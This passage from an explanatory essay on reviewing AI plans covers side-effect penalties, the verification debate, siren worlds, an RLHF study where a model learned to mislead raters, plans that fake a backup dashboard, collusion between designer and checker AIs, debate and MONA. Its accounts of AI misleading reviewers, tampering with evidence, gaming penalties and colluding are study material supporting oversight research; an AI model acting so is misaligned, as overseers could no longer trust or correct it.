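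Taheri and colleagues give no separate score for harmless parts that do harm together, so their results don't show how well RuleGraph detects them. In most of the mixed instructions, one part was harmful by itself. To test what the separate plans for each rule contribute, the researchers had a single planner handle all the rules at once. Two attacks then succeeded, and the share handled correctly fell from 83.5 to 67 per cent. The researchers scored the plans without having a robot carry them out. A language model labelled the outcomes, and people verified the labels. The researchers don't claim that RuleGraph can stop every attack.

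One example shows how a stated rule can fail to serve its purpose. The robot is instructed to move a carbon monoxide detector from its socket to a closet shelf, which disables the detector. RoboGuard's generated rules forbade switching the detector off but did not cover removing it, and one rule even required it to end up on the shelf. RuleGraph rejected the instruction.

### Harms that nobody wrote a rule for

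RuleGraph relies on a language model to recognise harms that no specific rule describes. Side-effect measures take a different approach, which is to compare the predicted result of a plan with what would have happened otherwise, and treat large unrequested differences with suspicion. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed such a measure for agents that learn by trial and error. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

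total = reward − *β* × *d*

Here *d* is the distance between the actual state and a comparison state called the baseline, and *β* sets how much side effects matter. The reward allows an agent to break eggs for an omelette, while the penalty discourages it from breaking a vase to save a few steps.

A simple choice of *d* is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. This treats all irreversible changes alike, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead average the loss over every possible state. If each state is either reachable or not, their measure is

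*d* = (states reachable from the baseline but no longer reachable) / (all states).

Suppose there are two files that nobody can restore once they are deleted. All four possible states are reachable while both files exist. Deleting one file puts two states out of reach, so *d* is 0.5. Deleting both leaves only the state with no files, so *d* is 0.75. The measure can also count disclosure if the state includes what people know. The company can withdraw the auditor's access, but it can't return to a state in which the auditor has never read the records.

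Krakovna and colleagues show why choosing the baseline is difficult, using grid worlds, which are simple simulated environments made of squares. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people want. In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person. Eating the sushi would be an irreversible change, so an agent using their measure took the sushi off the belt, although this did nothing for its own task. For the customer records, this baseline would count every order customers place during the move as a side effect of the plan.

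The baseline can instead be the state that would have resulted from doing nothing. Orders then appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out, but the agent may now undo its own work. In another world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would otherwise carry it to its destruction. Because the vase is broken in the baseline, an intact vase counts as a deviation. With some versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt.

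Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer to compare each action with skipping only that action. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it receives the reward, and has no reason to undo the rescue. To capture delayed effects, they also predict what would happen next with and without the action, assuming the agent does nothing further. For the server plan, this means continuing the simulation past step 5 until at least the following morning, when the first backup will be in the folder.

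This baseline worked well in their experiments, but they point out a weakness. When a car is on a winding road, doing nothing at any point leads to a crash, so the penalty ignores damage the crash would have caused anyway, such as spilt coffee. The server plan has the same problem if the old server's lease ends on Friday. The invoice program will stop on Friday whether or not anyone runs step 4, so comparing the two futures a week later shows no difference. The company would still want a plan that moved the program to the new server. A better baseline might be "what a careful administrator would have done", but somebody would have to define that for each job.

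A reviewer of a fixed plan can compare it with several baselines. Each comparison requires only one or two more simulations, and the reviewer can read the lists of differences without turning them into a penalty. The sushi and vase problems arise because an agent changes its behaviour to reduce a score. They are less serious when a person uses the comparison only to see what a plan would change, unless the planner learns that plans with short lists get approved.

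The comparison can reveal harms that no one wrote a rule against, but only if the model includes the relevant facts. If the model doesn't include the invoice program, the program is missing from both futures. Krakovna and colleagues also had the advantage of working with tiny worlds. They write that the exact measure, which considers every pair of states, is impractical for anything more complex than a grid world, and suggest using a sample of representative states instead.

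A move between servers may change thousands of log files, timestamps and temporary settings, and the auditor's access to customer records could be one change among them. The basic measure weights all states equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. Somebody would then have to judge how many lost log files are as bad as one outsider reading a customer's address.

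## Plans that look good to the reviewer but are not

A reviewer may approve a bad plan because they don't know enough to judge it. Most people would approve a faulty chemotherapy schedule from a confident planner, even if the planner offered only that schedule and wasn't trying to deceive them. A reviewer may also approve a bad plan because the planner compared thousands of candidates and kept the one most likely to pass. This search favors plans with real merits, but also plans the reviewer tends to overrate. This can happen even if the reviewer is an expert, since experts make mistakes too.

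### Plans beyond the reviewer's knowledge

When Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky in 2012, one of his targets was report(), the function meant to explain the machine's choice. His example was Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn and the user asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a position that a formula has scored. Nobody can read that. He also imagined a planner that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, when people can't check for themselves that the protein will fold as claimed. (Biologists now have programs that predict many protein shapes, but using them means trusting one machine's prediction to check another's.)

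In 2022 he made a stronger claim about "pivotal acts", his term for actions big enough to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. He argued that a plan for such an act would work because the planner knew things that people didn't, so people couldn't use their own knowledge to foresee all its results. If people can fully foresee what a planner's plans will do, the planner must be weaker than people in that field. He compared the reviewer to someone in the thirteenth century who sees a complete and correct design for an air conditioner but doesn't know the physics that makes the air come out cold.

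A reviewer rarely needs to foresee everything. A medieval reader shown the design for a refrigerator, for example, would only have to decide whether the machine is safe to have in the house. Even that might be too hard, because some early refrigerators used poisonous gases, and the reader would have no reason to ask about them.

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, an essay by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, a user asks a future language model to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The design works as promised, so he shares it online and the world gets clean power. He never thinks to ask whether people could easily turn the generator into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but nothing prompted it to mention this. People eventually work it out, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

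The design is complete and honest. A simulation would show the generator producing power, and a proof would cover only the rules someone had written. The user also cannot take the design back after sharing it.

Wentworth concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on a person asking the right questions. He would rather put the burden on designers, who can, for example, build a table saw that stops when the blade touches skin. A designer has to think of a crucial question only once to build it into the system. If users overlook such a question once in every hundred plans, they have a 95 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 300 plans.

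Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learn how accidents happen, so mistakes might become rare fast enough to keep the total small. That argument is reasonable for table saws, but it requires people to survive the early mistakes. Another noted that getting a design isn't the only obstacle to building a nuclear bomb. A truck driver built a copy of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources as a hobby, yet home-made nuclear explosions have not become common.

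A reviewer could handle this case by asking whether someone could use each plan as a weapon. The problem is harder when the danger is of a kind no one has listed.

### Is it easier to check a plan than to produce one?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't verify such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. He also rejects the idea that safety depends on a single decisive act. AI systems could help through many smaller contributions, which people would presumably have a better chance of checking.

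Many examples support his view. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points out that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking an answer takes a split second. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly see whether it works. Even Yudkowsky's 2012 reply mentions that researchers needed about thirty years to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, but anyone can check a solution by making the moves.

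Wentworth thinks checking a solution seems easier than producing one because people look mostly at problems whose answers happen to be easy to check. As a counterexample, he points out that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. Christiano answered that he wouldn't need such a method, because if he asked for a program that stops and got one he couldn't follow, he would send it back and ask for another. A reviewer can also send back a plan and ask for another, as Drexler recommends when a plan is poorly explained.

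Wentworth is more worried about work that somebody has designed to fool the reviewer. A programmer can write secure software by keeping to simple methods, but a reviewer of someone else's software has to rule out every possible attack. He suspects that reviewing scientific papers seems easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. If missing one carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that penalty either. He thinks a meaningful risk of being caught cheating is enough for delegating work. That risk may deter a contractor who wants to be hired again, but it offers little protection when a single bad plan that passes review could delete the only copy of a database.

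Part of the disagreement disappears if we ask what exactly the reviewer is checking. Showing that a plan has a fault takes one example, whereas showing that it has none means ruling out every possible fault. The same piece of work usually has properties of both kinds:

| Work | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Pages load and photos upload | No attacker can get in |
| Office chair | Price and size | It won't hurt the owner's back after ten years |
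| Fusion generator | It produces power | Nobody can turn it into a weapon |
| Server plan | Each step can run | The auditor learns nothing they shouldn't |

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth considers things he has bought, such as his keyboard, desk and refrigerator. If checking were easy, delegating the manufacture of such goods should work well, but he thinks buyers often end up with faults they didn't notice, such as poor ergonomics. In a reply to a commenter, he says that one hard-to-check property is enough to cause a serious problem if people's lives depend on it, though he doesn't claim that most important properties are hard to check.

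The commenter complained that Wentworth was attacking the claim that checking is *easy*, when Christiano had said only that it is *easier* than producing. The distinction matters for very ambitious plans. If a plan would take people a thousand years to produce and fifty to check, checking is twenty times easier but still takes too long for anyone to do it.

Christiano's position seems right for work where a fault shows up as a definite example and rejecting a plan does little harm, while Wentworth's seems to fit work where the harm is slow or hidden and a single mistake can't be undone. The chance that an approved plan is sound also depends on how often the planner succeeds. A reviewer might approve every sound plan and one bad plan in ten. If half of the planner's plans are sound, 91 per cent of the approved plans will be sound. If the job is so hard that only one plan in a hundred is sound,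 91 per cent of the approved plans will be bad. For nine in ten approved plans to be sound on the hard job, the reviewer could approve only about one bad plan in 900.

### The best-looking of a thousand plans

That calculation assumes that the planner's bad plans are ordinary failures, but a search can also favour failures that a reviewer won't notice. In 2014, Armstrong imagined a malicious AI that can only propose future worlds and the steps that would bring them about. It has to do this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds. But a future world is far more complicated than any tests people can apply to it, so the AI can design what Armstrong calls a siren world, which passes every test but contains terrible suffering where nobody looks.

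If siren worlds are possible, a program that scores every possible world by the same tests will find them even without a malicious AI. It will also find what Armstrong calls marketing worlds. These may hide no deliberate evil, but everything in them serves to impress the inspector. He compares a world of independently happy people with a world of puppets. The puppet world has the advantage on any test of visible happiness, because the puppets' owner can make them appear to feel anything.

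A simple calculation shows how much a search of this kind inflates appearances. Suppose the search compares 1,000 plans, and each plan's apparent value is its true value plus an error. The true value and the error are independent, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Their variances add up to 2, so the apparent values have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking plan has an average apparent value of about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.

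To find how much of this is real, let *V* be the variance of the true values and *E* the variance of the errors. Then

expected true value = apparent value × *V* / (*V* + *E*).

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the winner's true value is about 2.3 and the other 2.3 is error. The gap widens as the planner compares more plans:

| Plans compared | Apparent value of the best-looking plan | Its true value | True value of the plan that is really best |
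|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

This is disappointing but not dangerous. The winner is still far better than a typical plan, and when the planner compares 1,000 plans, the chance that the winner is worse than average is only 1 in 1,001. Searching more plans also continues to help.

The result is different if the reviewer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than the normal curve allows. Suppose the chance of an error greater than *x* is 1/*x*², for any *x* above 1. On average, one plan in 1,000 will have an error above 32, and one in a million will have an error above 1,000. True values still follow the normal curve, so the highest true value among a million plans is only about 5. The plan the reviewer rates highest is then almost always the one with the largest error, and its true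 value is close to that of a plan picked at random.

A reviewer's errors could easily be small for most plans but enormous for a few, since an argument can completely convince the reviewer of something false. Picking the plan that looks best can also turn out worse than picking at random if looking good uses up resources needed to do the work well, as when a project spends its budget on presentation.

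Armstrong's main remedy is to search less hard. One way is to choose at random among the acceptable plans instead of taking the top one. Suppose one plan in 1,000 contains a trick that always puts it near the top. If the planner compares 1,000 plans and the reviewer takes the best-looking one, the chance of choosing a trick plan is about 63 per cent. If the reviewer picks at random from the 100 best-looking plans, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. With the equal variances used earlier, the true value of an honest plan falls from 2.3 to about 1.2, so the reviewer gives up nearly half of the gain for this safety.

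This works only if trick plans are rare among the candidates. A planner that writes its plans to score well can fill all 100 top places with trick plans. Armstrong also suggests limiting a search to the outcomes of 25 realistic yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million futures. He requires that none of the decisions involve switching on an AI that is itself trying to pass the inspection.

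A search can also be dangerous when nobody is trying to deceive. A commenter on the fusion scenario supposed that 99 in 100 inventors of a home reactor would notice that it could become a bomb and keep quiet, while the one who didn't notice would publish. A language model that imitates published writing would then reproduce that inventor's article.

### Training a planner on approval

Training can do this kind of selection before the planner writes anything. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training adjusts the model to earn higher ratings. If the raters regularly mistake one kind of bad answer for a good one, training encourages that kind. Yudkowsky points out that human raters make systematic errors, so a model that learns to predict their ratings perfectly will also learn their errors. The earlier arithmetic relied on errors being independent,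 which they aren't when raters share blind spots.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an early test with people. The researchers used reading questions and programming problems whose answers a program could check. They trained a language model on feedback, then hired people from a freelancing site and universities to judge its answers from before and after the training. For each version, they measured how often the answers were correct, how often people approved of them, how often people judged wrongly, and how often people accepted a wrong answer.

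The last measure covers only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong. This makes the comparison fairer, because if training had taught the model to answer the easy questions, its remaining mistakes would be on hard ones, where people are easier to fool anyway.

The researchers checked whether approval rose more than correctness could justify and whether people made more mistakes as judges. They report that training made the model misleading in this way on both sets of tasks. Nobody had asked it to mislead anyone, so the result is good evidence that approval alone can produce the effect. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect for plans, because a reading question has one short answer, whereas a reviewer can simulate a plan or test it against rules, and persuasive writing affects neither method.

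### Plans that change what the reviewer will see

A planner can also earn approval by changing the evidence. Suppose the company judges its backups by a dashboard that shows a green light after each successful nightly backup. A plan could change a setting so that the light is always green. If the reviewer asks what the dashboard will show next month, the planner can accurately answer "green". Its world model may well represent that the backups are missing, but the reviewer didn't ask about that or can't confirm the answer.

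Researchers call facts of this sort latent knowledge, and getting a model to report them is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The obvious approach is to train the model to answer questions such as "Is there a backup?" in cases where people think they know the answer. But the model could learn either to report what its world model contains or to predict what a person would conclude:

| What happened | Light | What a person concludes | Answer from the world model | Answer that imitates a person |
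|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backup worked | Green | There is a backup | Yes | Yes |
| The backup failed | Red | There is no backup | No | No |
| The backup failed and someone changed the light | Green | There is a backup | No | Yes |

The first two rows don't distinguish the honest model from the imitator. If the third case comes up in training, the person will mark the honest answer as wrong, so training will favour the imitator.

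Better evidence makes the case in the third row less common. The company could restore a few files from the backup every week, which is harder to fake than a light. But a more capable planner might fake the restored files too. Yudkowsky argues that this cycle of better checks and better fakes has no natural end, because whatever a camera shows, some possible world would look right on camera and be a disaster outside its view.

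A reviewer can find the tampering in a fixed plan without relying on the model's answers, because the step that changes the light has to be in the list. But the reviewer may not recognise that step as tampering, particularly if it looks like routine maintenance.

### Critics and debate

A second AI system could help the reviewer recognise a plan that looks good but is not. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argues that people are bad at finding every bug in a large program but can much more easily decide whether a suspected bug is real. A critic for the server plan could point out that step 3 puts customer records in folder F and step 5 opens the folder to the auditor. The administrator could confirm this in under a minute.

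Christiano and Wentworth argued about whether this is true of software. Christiano asked for an example of a flaw that is still hard to confirm after somebody has pointed it out. Wentworth replied that people would usually fail to notice such flaws, so not having seen any is little evidence that they are rare. He also mentioned juries, which are notoriously unreliable even though they hear each side point out the other's errors. (Another commenter objected that juries may be unreliable for other reasons.) Christiano answered with informal evidence from a programming contest in which people try to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. He looked at some of the results and found that even laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out. He had not seen an attack that still took much time or expertise to recognise after that.

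Both men have a point, but Christiano's evidence applies more closely to a fixed plan. Running code or server commands on a spare machine can settle an argument about them. But a critic that warns how a politician will react to an email is making another forecast, and the reviewer may be no better at judging that warning than the plan itself.

A reviewer who fixes every fault a critic reports may still not know whether the plan is sound, because the critic may have missed other faults or found them and not reported them.

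Debate goes further by letting the planner answer the critic in front of a human judge. For plans with a precise model, this can save an enormous amount of reading. Suppose a planner claims that a plan of about a million steps reaches its goal, and the critic disagrees:

1. The planner writes down the state halfway through the plan.
2. The critic chooses the half that it thinks is wrong.
3. The planner writes down the state in the middle of that half, and the critic chooses again.
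4. After twenty rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

If the plan doesn't reach the goal, at least one half must fail to do what the planner claims, and the same is true in every later round. A critic that can trace the plan will therefore always lead the judge to a false step. If the planner's claims are all true, the planner will win whatever the critic chooses. The method resembles the halving in Bylander's search for long plans. In theory, a judge with modest computing power could use such debates to settle any PSPACE problem, provided both sides play perfectly.

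Real debaters may not play perfectly. Suppose exactly one step is false and the critic knows this but can't tell which. If it guesses in each of the twenty rounds, its chance of ending at the false step is about one in a million. The planner can then win the debate with a bad plan by making the error hard to locate. Debate is also limited to facts that both sides can state precisely, so if the states leave out the invoice program, twenty correct rounds will not reveal it.

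### Rival planners

In Drexler's proposed open agency, several models write plans, and he expects people to discard most of them. This gives the reviewer real alternatives, but choosing the best-looking of many plans also favors plans that look better than they are.

Several independent evaluations reduce the inflation. In the example with 1,000 plans, averaging the scores of two evaluators whose errors are independent halves the variance of the error and raises the winning plan's true value from 2.3 to about 2.6. If both evaluators make the same errors, the true value stays at 2.3. Drexler asks for diverse and independent evaluators, but he also notes that his proposal describes roles, and that large, highly capable models could fill any or all of them. A company that used copies of one model as planner and critic would have separate roles without much independence.

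The evaluators might also cooperate with the planner. Yudkowsky gives an example in which one AI designs a machine and another, with different goals, checks it. The designer commits to sharing its eventual gains with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can confirm this commitment, for instance by reasoning about the designer's code, it gains more by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it. People can't analyse the code this way, so the deal excludes them.

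This worry assumes that both systems have goals beyond the current task. Drexler's tasks have limits on time and money, which should leave the systems less to bargain over, although limiting a task doesn't guarantee that a system's goals are limited. The number of critics also matters, because one honest report is enough if a person can confirm it. Suppose five critics know of a fault and each has an even chance of staying silent. All five will stay silent about 3 per cent of the time if they decide independently, but half of the time if they are copies that always decide alike.

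People can test critics by giving them plans with deliberate faults, as researchers do with the physicists who review radiotherapy plans. A critic that regularly misses them is useless, whatever the reason. Passing the test is less conclusive, because a capable critic might recognise which faults were planted and report only those.

### Approval before the outcome

Developers can also change what the planner's training rewards. If the reward depends on results, training will favour any plan that produces good-looking results, including plans that tamper with the dashboard. Instead, reviewers can rate a plan before it runs, based on what they expect it to achieve, and training can use only those ratings. This approach is called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). It is "myopic" because later results don't affect the planner's reward, although reviewers do consider them when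 approving its steps.

Suppose the company wants fewer failed backups, and three plans are on offer (the numbers are made up):

| Plan | Reviewer's rating beforehand, out of 10 | Green lights afterwards | Nights with a real backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the faulty disk | 8 | 95% | 95% |
| Keep the light green | 1 | 100% | 60% |
| Make an unfamiliar change to the backup software | 3 | 99% | 99% |

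Training on green lights favours the fake, and training on the reviewer's rating favours the new disk. The unfamiliar change is the best plan, but neither method finds it, because the reviewer doesn't understand why it would work. The drawback of this approach is that a planner rewarded only for what people can foresee has little incentive to discover plans beyond their understanding, which are the plans Yudkowsky's argument concerns.

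Rating plans in advance removes the reward for secretly altering the results, but a planner can still earn a higher rating by writing persuasively. If it convinces the reviewer that a permanently green light will "reduce alert fatigue", the reviewer might rate the plan 7 instead of 1. Developers would still need simulations, critics or some other check that doesn't depend on how well the planner argues.

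### Forecasts from a system without goals

Another proposal is to build a separate system that has no goals in the world and only estimates probabilities. A person or program would give it the plan and ask, for example, how likely it is that someone outside the company will read the customer records. If the estimate is above a set limit, such as one in 10,000, the plan doesn't run. In the fusion scenario, the system could estimate the chance that someone will build a weapon from the design. It could automatically answer the same standard questions about every plan, so no user would have to remember to ask them.

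The predictor has no plan of its own to favour, but its mistakes can still influence which plan the company uses, because the planner can search for them. Suppose the predictor wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000. A planner that submits a single harmful plan will rarely get it through, but one that can submit 3,000 different versions has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The company should therefore count the rejections and stop the planner after a few. Limiting it to five attempts reduces the chance to about 0.5 per cent.

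The predictor could also have learned to forecast what people will report instead of what will happen. If so, it would give the same wrong answer about the backups as the imitator in the dashboard example.

A forecast can change the world too, even if the system takes no other action. Yudkowsky's 2012 reply discusses a commenter's story about a machine whose task is to give accurate predictions. A patient asks it for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that there is no cure and that death is certain and near. The patient believes it, gives up and dies. The prediction was accurate and the disease was gone at no cost, but the patient might have lived if the machine had answered differently.

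Developers can weaken this incentive by scoring the predictor only on forecasts that nobody reads until the outcome is known, so that it can't improve its score by influencing readers. But a harmful plan has an outcome only if somebody runs it. The developers would therefore have to train the predictor on past events and on harms small enough to risk, and hope that its accuracy carries over to larger harms.
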